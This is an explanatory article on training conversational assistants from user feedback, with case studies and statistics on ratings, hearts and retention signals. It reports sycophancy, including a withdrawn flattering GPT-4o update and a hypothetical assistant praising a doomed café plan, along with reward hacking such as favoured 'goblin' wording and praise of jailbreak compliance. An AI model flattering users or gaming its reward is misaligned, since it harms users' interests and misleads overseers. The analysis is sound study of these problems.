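# Tuning conversational assistants on user satisfaction and engagement signals

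## What it means to tune an assistant on its users' reactions

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT answer people in ordinary language, and the companies that run them record how people react. Some users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or write a complaint. These deliberate judgments are explicit feedback. Far more often, users simply rephrase the question, ask for another version, carry on chatting, leave, or come back the next day. When a company treats this behaviour as a judgment of the answer, it is using implicit feedback. The term "user signal" covers both. Tuning an assistant on user signals means changing it to improve a chosen signal, for example to get more thumbs-up, fewer rephrased questions or more return visits. However, people can like an answer and return for more even when it has done them no good.

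### From language model to assistant

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns from an enormous body of writing to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but does not behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to executive orders, a gambling statute and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, an assistant built on the same base, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

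Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the classic post-training recipe, which they used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good replies to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked alternative replies to some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how a person will judge a reply. The last step was reinforcement learning. The assistant wrote replies to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely. No human judged the replies in this step, so the reward model's errors directly affected the assistant's training.

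The usual reward model gives a reply y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B equals σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either reply. If A scores 2 points higher, the annotator prefers A about 88% of the time. During reinforcement learning, developers normally subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the assistant's replies drift from those of the starting model, because optimizing the score alone can lead to repetitive or nonsensical replies.

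The method worked well enough to change the industry. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Companies now combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers, and says their relative weights shape the resulting model. Companies can add user signals as another reward with its own weight.

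### Paid annotators and users

The outcome of this recipe depends on whose judgment the reward model predicts. Ouyang and colleagues used 40 screened contractors who followed the researchers' instructions, and said openly that they did not equate these contractors' preferences with human values in general.

Developers still rely heavily on paid judgment. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Hundreds of contractors do this work, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, an account of the same investigation. They read an anonymised excerpt of a real chat, summarise what the user wanted, and rate several candidate replies from one to seven. Under the guidelines, they should mark down flattery, emojis and stock AI phrasing. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly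 read by humans to improve responses* puts the pay at over $50 an hour and cites a reviewer's complaint that the guidelines keep changing and are often contradictory.

Unlike a contractor, a user usually sees only one reply and has no rule book. The user knows things that no contractor can know, such as what the question really meant and whether the code ran. But the user is also the person whom the reply praises or contradicts, and has little reason to give a low mark to enjoyable praise, as a contractor with a guideline against flattery can. Tuning on user signals always makes the person who wrote the prompt the judge of the reply. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether that person should be the judge, given the risk of sycophancy (telling people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or of their interests).

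Companies still want these signals, partly because bought data is expensive. Lambert describes a data contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one, and thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reach a final model. User signals are a by-product of running the service, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day.

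The better reason is that the signals come from the product's users. Hired annotators who invent their own conversations choose different topics than the public does, so the assistant is trained on the wrong topics. Having contractors rate real chats closes part of that gap, because the prompts come from users even though the ratings don't.

### Four places where signals act

The most direct way to use reactions is to turn them into rewards for training. Meta did this with heart reactions for a general assistant, and OpenAI did it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users. This training changes the model's parameters, and so its behaviour towards everyone, including people who never reacted.

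Companies also use these signals to choose which finished candidate to release. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour. Before a launch, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns in a small group of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven-day tests of Meta's role-play characters that compared how widely and how deeply people engaged with each new version. A company that builds several candidates for each release and keeps the one users like best is optimising on user signals, even if it never uses them in training.

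The third place is the product around the model, including its system prompt and features. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and companies can change it without retraining the model. As for features, ChatGPT has shown reminders to take a break during long sessions since August 2025, and OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how they appear.

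Finally, an assistant can adapt to a single user through memory, by keeping notes on earlier conversations and using them in later ones. The notes change the model's input but not the model itself. A note that a user dislikes criticism may make the assistant less critical of that user, much as a reward based on user reactions could make it less critical of everyone. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general increase.

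### XiaoIce and BlenderBot 3x

The practice is older than ChatGPT. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures its success by the expected number of conversation turns per session. The average rose from 5 in the first generation to 23 by 2016 and stayed there through 2018, while conversations between humans averaged 9 in the team's own study. Because a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation but drives people away later, the team averaged the measure over one to six months of use. They also added skills for getting tasks done, which shorten conversations, expecting that usefulness would strengthen users' bond with XiaoIce in the long run. One exchange of messages in China lasted more than 29 hours, and the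 team set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect users' health, even though longer conversations raised its measure of success.

Meta's BlenderBot 3x relied on users' judgments rather than the length of their chats. Its predecessor, BlenderBot 3, was released online to US adults in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed about 227,000 of its conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Nearly a third of users gave a thumbs up or down at least once, but only about 4% of the bot's messages received one. The team estimated that roughly 30% of users were trying to trick the bot or sending it abuse.

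In trials with a smaller model, training on users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only slightly raised the share of replies that the team's reward model scored as good, from 83.3% to 85.1%. The share reached 89.5% when the team first trained a reward model on the ratings, used it to label the bot's messages as good or bad, and then trained the bot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Public dialogue datasets, which also contained good and bad examples, brought no improvement, which supports the case for data from real users. In the final comparison, human evaluators judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

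Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge messages that users had already rated. The crowdworkers approved of about 90% of the messages that users had liked, but also of 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical and 38% of those marked off topic. A reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave the right label 80.7% of the time. One trained on roughly a quarter as many crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and a combination of the two reached 89.2%. I don't think this proves that users judge badly, because the right answers for the test came from crowdworkers. If a user found a reply beside the point and three crowdworkers found it fine, the test counted the user as wrong.

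### Satisfaction, engagement and benefit

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measure satisfaction, meaning how good the user judges a reply or a conversation to be. The number of turns per session measures engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product. Neither measures benefit, meaning whether the conversation left the user better off by standards they would endorse on reflection.

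Suppose a woman who plans to open a second café asks an assistant what it thinks of her figures. The rent is too high for the trade she can expect, but the assistant calls the plan bold and well thought out, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up. She comes back every day for six weeks to work on the menu and the name, signs the lease, and loses her savings. She was satisfied at the time and used the assistant often, but it left her worse off. If the assistant had pointed out the rent problem on the first day, she might have closed the window in annoyance and kept her money, and the company would have recorded a thumbs-down and a lost user.

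OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) recognises part of this. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about how long they stayed. It also counts daily, weekly and monthly return visits as evidence of usefulness. That is reasonable for somebody who comes back with a new tax question each spring, but the café owner also came back, so a return visit doesn't by itself show that the assistant was useful.

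A platform with good intentions can still misread what its users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. After each item, the reflective side has had enough with probability 1 − q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. But with probability p, an item makes the impulsive side continue straight to the next one, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items to the average session.

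Suppose each wanted item is worth 1.5 to the user, each unwanted item is worth nothing, and the time spent on each item would be worth 1 elsewhere. With q = 0.9, the user wants ten items and gains 5 more from them than from spending the time elsewhere.

| Chance p that an item hooks the impulsive side | Average session, in items | Net gain to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
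| 0.9 | 19, if the user came at all | −4 |

As p rises, engagement climbs while the user's gain shrinks, until a user who foresees this stops visiting. Sessions also grow longer if q rises, but then the user is better off. A platform that observes only session length cannot tell which of the two has risen. Kleinberg and colleagues had streams of posts and videos in mind, where moving to the next item takes no effort. A chat user has to write something to continue, which probably lowers p, but a longer session could still mean either.

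### How a proxy stops working

A company cannot observe benefit directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Annotators' preferences are a proxy as well. Lambert points out that ordinary training on them assumes that what annotators reward in a controlled setting matches what users want, and suggests implicit feedback from users as one possible remedy. That feedback is also a proxy. It may be a better one, but Lambert also warns that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward function as the function becomes more specific.

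Optimising for thumbs-up ratings weakens their correlation with benefit to the user. Among an untuned assistant's replies, the two tend to go together, because the replies differ mostly in whether they are correct, clear and to the point. Early training on the ratings removes plain mistakes, so both rise. Once most of the mistakes are gone, further gains in ratings have to come from other features, such as a more confident tone or praise for the question. These features always affected the ratings, but larger differences between replies outweighed them. Training now selects for them, and benefit levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without bringing about what the score was meant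 to measure.

An experiment by Anthropic researchers, which Lambert recounts, showed the first part of this. They split a set of human preferences in two, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned an assistant against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. Because both halves came from the same kind of judgment, this check can expose the quirks of one reward model but not a taste that all the judges share. If the judges in both halves like flattery, for example, a more flattering assistant will score higher on both models.

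Some reward hacking is easy to spot. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT's goblin problem* describes how OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT and found that the reward favoured replies containing the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI discovered the habit when it examined the model's verbal habits after users complained of an oddly overfamiliar manner. Flattery is harder to catch this way because flattered users are less likely to complain and more likely to press the thumbs-up.

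## Choosing a signal and measuring satisfaction and frustration

A company that tunes an assistant on its users' reactions must first decide which reactions to count. Deliberate ratings are the easiest to interpret, but they are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of Meta AI, a general assistant, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found hearts on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages.

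Feedback in users' own words is more common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 300 multi-turn chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models. After removing offensive and non-English chats, they found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Users rephrased a request 37 times, told the model it was wrong 31 times, asked for something missing 24 times and praised it 9 times.

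Companies can observe leaving and coming back for nearly everybody, but this behaviour has many more possible causes.

| Signal | How common | Who gives it | When it arrives | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns in Google's coding assistant | People willing to interrupt what they are doing | Usually soon after the reply | Pleasure at flattery, dislike of a correct answer |
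| Heart | About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages | Often people in warm or personal chats | Often at the end of a chat | A friendly goodbye |
| Written complaint | 31 in 223 multi-turn LMSYS chats | People who still want an answer | In the next message | A bad mood, a changed request |
| Regenerating | No rate reported | People who want another version and don't explain why | Soon after the reply | Curiosity, a wish for several options |
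| Rephrasing | 37 in the same 223 chats | People who think the assistant misunderstood | In the next message | An unclear first question |
| Copying | No rate reported | People who need the text elsewhere | After some reading | Testing a doubtful answer, showing a colleague a mistake |
| Continuing | About two-thirds of conversations in Nam and colleagues' data | Anyone with more to say | Usually within minutes | An unsolved problem, curiosity, habit |
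| Leaving | Every conversation | Everyone | After a silence whose length the company chooses | Success, giving up, a ringing phone |
| Returning | Known for every user with an account | People with a new reason to visit | Hours to weeks later | Habit, dependence, an employer's choice of software |

These rates depend on the product's interface. Users will heart fewer replies if it takes a long press instead of a tap, and they can't regenerate a reply if there is no button for it. According to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), even small interface changes can noticeably alter the amount and type of implicit feedback. For example, copying may jump after a redesign only because the copy button has moved.

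The longer the delay before a signal appears, the harder it is to tell what caused it. A thumbs-down applies to one reply, but if somebody stops using the assistant, the cause could be any of dozens of earlier replies or something unrelated to the assistant, such as a new job.

### Who gives feedback and who stays silent

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These users are unlikely to be typical. Research on recommender systems, reviewed in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), suggests that explicit feedback over-represents expressive people and that users are less willing to give it in complex tasks than in entertainment.

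Average ratings can be badly distorted if users rate good and bad replies at different rates. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies, of which 800 are good. If 1% of users press thumbs-up after a good reply and 5% press thumbs-down after a bad one, the company receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the replies were good. In general, if a share q of replies is good, and users rate good and bad replies at rates a and b, the positive share of ratings is qa / (qa + (1 − q)b). This equals q only when a and b are the same, or when the replies are all good or all bad.

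The company sees the 18 ratings but not a or b. It would receive the same 18 ratings if only 444 replies had been good and users had rated 1.8% of both good and bad replies. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help it determine which explanation was right.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployment in which 34% of ratings were positive but the corrected estimate of the share of good replies was 83%. The 83% figure comes from an earlier filing on their own method. For a public test, they took replies that GPT-4 had already scored and simulated users who were more likely to rate bad replies and replies on certain topics. The plain average of the ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points.

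Their correction sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all traffic. It also requires a rough assumption about how readily users rate good and bad replies. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points with that assumption, but the statistical models were still off by 22 to 33 points without it. Morandi and Viswanathan think operators can get the necessary figures from their feedback logs. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up in a log depends on both how many replies were bad and who responds, so a company would still need an outside check, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

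Unhappy users don't always dominate the ratings. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) compared a week of thumbs ratings on Microsoft's Bing Copilot with praise and complaints in users' messages. Users gave more of their positive feedback by thumb and more of their negative feedback in writing, so counting only thumbs would have made the assistant look better than counting both.

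Some of this bias cancels out when a company compares two versions of an assistant, provided that users of both versions are equally likely to rate. But a friendlier version may make satisfied users more likely to rate, which would raise its ratings even if its answers were no better.

### Meta's test and the retention regression

Han and colleagues require a signal to be plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, which they measure with metrics such as retention. They say people often start by choosing a signal on "vibes" and check it later.

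Meta AI handles so many messages that hearts on even 0.1% of them provided enough data, but their meaning is less clear. Hearts are especially common in personal writing, recommendations and chats in which people bond with the assistant, and users often give one to close a conversation warmly. A missing heart is even harder to interpret. For example, users seldom give hearts to refusals, so a model trained to predict hearts sometimes gives low scores to correct refusals.

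For the third requirement, the team compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor was related to the odds of staying (the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving), while holding the other measured factors fixed, including how many prompts a person sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

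| First-day ratio, 10 percentage points higher | Odds of retention | Retention if it would otherwise be 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 8% higher | 41.9% |
| Thumbs-up | 5% higher | 41.2% |
| Thumbs-down | 7% lower | 38.3% |

The last column is an illustration, since 8% higher odds do not mean that 8% more users stay. At 40% retention, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. Multiplying by 1.08 gives odds of 0.72, or retention of 41.9%.

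Ten percentage points is also a very large change. If the ratio is the share of replies that received a heart, a ten-point rise means one extra heart for every ten replies, when the average is about one per thousand. Doubling the average would add only a tenth of a point. If the regression line held at that scale and hearts caused people to stay, that doubling would raise the odds of retention by less than 0.1%.

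The regression does not show a causal link between giving hearts and returning. People who like the assistant from the first day may do both for that reason. Controlling for the number of prompts removes only part of this difference, because two people who each send twenty prompts can differ greatly in enthusiasm. The reason for the visit also matters. Someone who wants company may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return the next evening than someone who wants to convert a recipe to metric units, regardless of what the assistant says.

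Training a model to earn hearts might not improve retention, even if the replies that earned hearts in the past did bring people back. For example, users might give hearts to unusually thoughtful advice and return for the advice. A model could then collect more hearts by adding affectionate goodbyes to ordinary advice, and hearts would no longer predict retention as they did in the regression. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to versions that attract different numbers of hearts and comparing how many users of each version stay.

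That experiment would still measure retention, and the café owner would count as retained because she came back for six weeks, even though she lost her savings. A signal can meet all three of Meta's requirements without showing that anybody was better off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave favourable ratings even to conversations that the researchers classed as potentially disempowering.

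Training directly on retention would avoid using heart reactions as a proxy, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, and signals with little connection to particular replies, are much harder to predict from a reply's text.

### Reading satisfaction from the conversation

Because so few users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, researchers have tried to estimate satisfaction from the conversations. The simplest method is to detect emotion. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the tone of each of a developer's messages after the first, and treated the label as a judgment of the assistant's previous reply. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, which gave them more than 13 times as many judgments as the buttons did.

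When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the automatic labels matched theirs 75% of the time. The model often wrongly labelled prompts as negative when they consisted mainly of pasted error messages, so the team added a step that separated the developer's own words from the pasted text. Even an accurate label records only how the developer felt, and a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

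Conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns on average, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. Rewarding this assistant for longer conversations would therefore have partly rewarded it for frustrating people. Developers with a more positive average tone in one four-week period were only slightly more likely to return in the next, with a correlation of 0.15.

#### Judges with learned rubrics

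Lin and colleagues' method, SPUR, was an early attempt to teach a language model to recognize user satisfaction in a particular product. GPT-4 read conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and listed up to three reasons for each rating. It then condensed the reasons into ten signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and ten of dissatisfaction, such as negative feedback. For a new conversation, it scored each sign from 0 to 10 and subtracted the dissatisfaction total from the satisfaction total.

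SPUR learned from about 400 Bing Copilot conversations and reached an F1 score of 75.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the cases a classifier flags that are correct with the share of all real cases it finds. GPT-4 without the rubric scored 68.3, and an ordinary reward model, trained on the preferences of people outside the conversation, scored 52.7. A simple linear model using a numerical summary of each conversation came close to SPUR, at 73.3. SPUR's clearer advantage is that a developer can see which signs produced a conversation's score.

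The Bing Copilot rubrics did not transfer well to task-oriented conversations, where assistants can disappoint people in different ways. A booking assistant, for example, can leave people to search for options themselves. On three sets of these conversations, rubrics learned from the same kind of conversation raised F1 by 9% to 21% over the Bing Copilot rubrics. Cost was also an obstacle because Bing Copilot had already held more than five billion conversations, so the team trained small, cheap classifiers to imitate GPT-4 on individual signs of satisfaction or frustration.

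SPUR rates whole conversations, and *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found that it performed poorly on single messages. Later work suggests that general-purpose judges also do poorly on them. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, meals, gifts or courses of study. Scores from language-model judges given no information about the user correlated with the users' own ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. The correlation rose to 0.36 for a judge given notes on the user's earlier ratings and preferences.

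Much of that gain may come from knowing how a person uses the scale. Reusing a score from the same user's history, without judging the new reply, gave a correlation of 0.33. Two equally satisfied users can give a reply a 3 and a 5, so a company that pools users' ratings may mistake differences between users for differences between replies.

#### Follow-up messages

Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked for feedback instead of mood. They asked a language model to find passages in which users repeated themselves, corrected the assistant, complained, asked for something missing or offered praise. Of the 134 passages it flagged in the hand-labelled chats, 58 (43%) matched the human labels. These made up 58% of the feedback the humans had labelled. The researchers considered many of the model's errors debatable.

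The method produced about 174,000 pieces of feedback from the full million LMSYS conversations, two-thirds of which were too short to contain a follow-up. There were roughly 15 negative examples for every positive one. Users have a practical reason to correct an assistant, because it may do better next time, but thanking it brings no such benefit.

#### The shape of a dialogue

A conversation can also go badly without anybody complaining. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. Their method, TRACE, represents a conversation as a path through these embeddings and measures features such as how far the path drifts from the user's goal, how much the assistant repeats itself and how long each side takes.

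In one example from the TRACE paper, a user wanted to chat about a television programme. The assistant named the right show but the wrong episode, apologised twice in similar words and took too long to answer. The user abruptly changed the subject and soon left, saying "Thanks for talking to me". A classifier that looks for gratitude could count that goodbye as praise. TRACE instead uses the repeated apologies, the delay and the change of subject as signals.

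The team tested TRACE on about 2,100 conversations that paid participants had rated for satisfaction. Given two conversations with different ratings, TRACE picked the higher-rated one 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read the transcripts was right 70.0% of the time, and a combination of the two was right 80.2% of the time. TRACE did better than the language model on creative tasks but worse on accessibility support, where users state their satisfaction more openly.

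Drift went with dissatisfaction in troubleshooting, but a conversation could drift and still be good when people were brainstorming. Some of the measures also depended on a goal that participants had written down for the study, and ordinary users don't supply one. The experiment tested only whether TRACE could predict ratings, not whether an assistant trained on these measures would please people or merely learn to produce conversations that score well on them.

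#### Behaviour around the answer

In ordinary web search, a person who spends more than 30 seconds on a page has usually found something useful. Many search engines now place an AI-generated summary above the results. If someone reads the summary and then spends a minute on a web page, the summary may have failed to answer the question, or it may have made them curious about something new.

In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify which explanation fits. Their system, STaRS, takes the query, the summary, the pages the person viewed or clicked, and any new search. It interprets each action separately as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then predicts a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers, from Renmin University and Baidu, used 6,589 searches from an unnamed company whose users had rated the summaries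 in a pop-up questionnaire.

On searches held back for testing, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings and were off by an average of 1.08 points on a five-point scale. The best method that ignored behaviour had a correlation of 0.37, and conventional statistical models that included behaviour reached about 0.41. Behaviour therefore added information, but the average error was large enough to make a single prediction unreliable. The training data also came only from people who answered the questionnaire, who may differ from those who ignored it.

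Mouse movements and gaze can help predict which reply a user prefers. Chang and colleagues recorded online workers' mouse movements, and estimated their gaze through webcams, while the workers compared replies from two assistants. Reward models given only the text predicted the preferred reply about 55% of the time, and adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Text alone predicted poorly partly because the replies came from capable models and covered topics the workers knew little about, so obvious mistakes were rare. In long replies the pointer followed the eyes fairly closely, because people had to scroll. The participants were paid and had consented, but a company that recorded its customers' gaze would face privacy objections.

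All these methods require deciding what the right answer is, which is difficult. Gooding and Grefenstette cite a large analysis of ChatGPT use in which a text classifier agreed only marginally with human judgments of users' satisfaction.

### Why follow-up feedback is difficult to train on

A company can learn more about where users struggle from their follow-up messages than from a thumbs-down, because users often explain what went wrong. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In their sample from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats, 85 of the 86 messages they counted from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. Very little of it was praise.

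Treating these signals as rewards is riskier. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found users praising the model for agreeing to improper requests. Many of the praised LMSYS prompts were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Training a model to imitate every praised reply would therefore partly teach it to comply with such requests. Automatic detection added more noise, since the researchers' improved detection prompt found only 36% of the feedback in fully labelled conversations.

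Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies using the users' complaints, and trained another model on the rewrites. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex requests. They also had a reward model compare the rewrites with fresh answers that the stronger model wrote without the complaints. On LMSYS prompts, the reward model preferred the rewrite 19% of the time when given only the original question, and 48% when also given the complaint.

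A complaint often adds a requirement that was missing from the question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the assistant should give that user a vegan recipe, but a model shouldn't learn that everyone who asks for pasta wants a vegan dish. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to remove such cases from real conversations. The model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone asking the same question.

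They nevertheless argue that feedback is a useful signal and that the judges miss its value. They planted 2,000 errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. A small model repaired 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a larger model repaired 95.6% and 86.3%. In the cases where the larger model repaired the error only with feedback, a strong language-model judge preferred the repaired answer just 54.6% of the time.

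A team could therefore collect useful corrections and use them successfully, yet conclude from its automatic tests that the corrections hadn't helped. The evidence is strongest for the planted errors, where human reviewers largely agreed with the automatic check of whether an answer had been repaired. But the feedback there came from the model that had planted the errors, so it could identify them exactly, and real complaints are often vaguer. The gains from feedback looked similar on real conversations, but there the reviewers agreed with the automatic check only slightly more often than chance.

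Liu and colleagues' warning still applies to training that simply rewards praise and punishes complaints. The later experiment supports a more careful approach, in which a company keeps the corrections that apply to everyone and checks whether each one fixed the error the user pointed out.

### A user who writes "never mind"

Suppose a shop owner asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up sales by month. He pastes it in and gets zero. He rephrases the question twice, copies two more formulas much like the first, writes "never mind" and closes the window. The next morning he returns to ask about parking permits.

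| Signal | What the company records | The obvious interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, hearts | Nothing | No opinion |
| Regenerating | Nothing | No wish for another version |
| Rephrasing | Two new attempts at the same question | Two failures |
| Copying | Three formulas copied | Three successes |
| Tone of the last message | Neutral or slightly negative | Mild disappointment at most |
| Shape of the dialogue | Similar questions and similar replies | Frustration |
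| Continuing | Four messages from the user | An engaged user |
| Leaving | No further messages | Finished or gave up |
| Returning | A visit the next day | A satisfied user |

A company that counts messages and return visits would record a success with this user, while one that counts rephrasings would record a failure. Neither measure shows what he meant by "never mind." He may have given up and added the figures by hand, or he may have noticed that his spreadsheet stored the sales figures as text, in which case the first formula was right.

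Users who write little give the company even less evidence of whether they are satisfied. Suppose one of his employees asks the same question once, copies a correct formula and leaves. Another also asks once, but copies a formula that omits December and leaves without noticing. The company records one message, one copy and no rating for each of them. Such short visits are common, and a third of the conversations in Nam and colleagues' data contained only one message from the user. The company could ask the two employees whether they were satisfied, but Chang and colleagues cite research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can reduce satisfaction. If it asked straight away, both would probably say yes, because nobody would notice the missing month until somebody checked the accounts.

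## Training a general assistant on user feedback

Once a company has chosen a signal, it can train a user-signal model, a reward model that predicts how users will react to a reply. It then trains the assistant to write replies that score well on that model. Han and colleagues describe this whole process, which they call Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback, for Meta AI. Their signal was heart reactions, which they had found to be plentiful enough, clearly positive and associated with retention.

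### From logged replies to a new model

Each example in Meta's training data contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's reply and a label, which was 1 if the user gave the reply a heart and 0 otherwise. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the team replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that predicts the probability that the reply will get a heart.

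Training adjusts this classifier to reduce its binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here N is the number of examples, yᵢ is the label of example i and pᵢ is the predicted probability of a heart. Only one of the two terms counts for each example, because the other is multiplied by zero. If a reply got a heart, a prediction of 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11, while a confident mistake such as 0.1 adds 2.30. The average loss is lowest when each prediction equals the actual share of hearts among replies of that kind.

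Because only 0.1% of messages have hearts, a classifier could get a very low loss by giving every message a near-zero chance of a heart. Meta therefore built a set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. This inflates the predicted probabilities. If the other examples were typical of ordinary traffic, the predicted odds are about 111 times too high, and a prediction of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. The ranking of replies, which is what matters for choosing between them, stays the same.

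Annotators usually compare two replies to the same prompt, whereas hearts come from separate conversations. To see how much this matters, the team took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic and discarded one reply from each pair at random. A classifier trained on the rest was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a standard reward model. But this test was easier than learning from hearts, because the random selection meant that the prompt didn't help predict the label. With hearts, the prompt does help, because people in warm, personal chats give more hearts whatever the assistant writes.

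On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen reply with a heart outscored a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the kinds of chat in which users tend to give hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rate in live tests. But Meta had not trained those versions to earn hearts, so they had not learned to exploit the heart model's errors.

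In the last step, Meta's assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, and the team trained it on the best. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model applied here too. Written out, the aim of such training is usually to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the assistant in training and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different replies have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. With β at zero, the assistant can drift as far as the reward takes it. If β is very large, it barely changes.

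### Meta's three assistants

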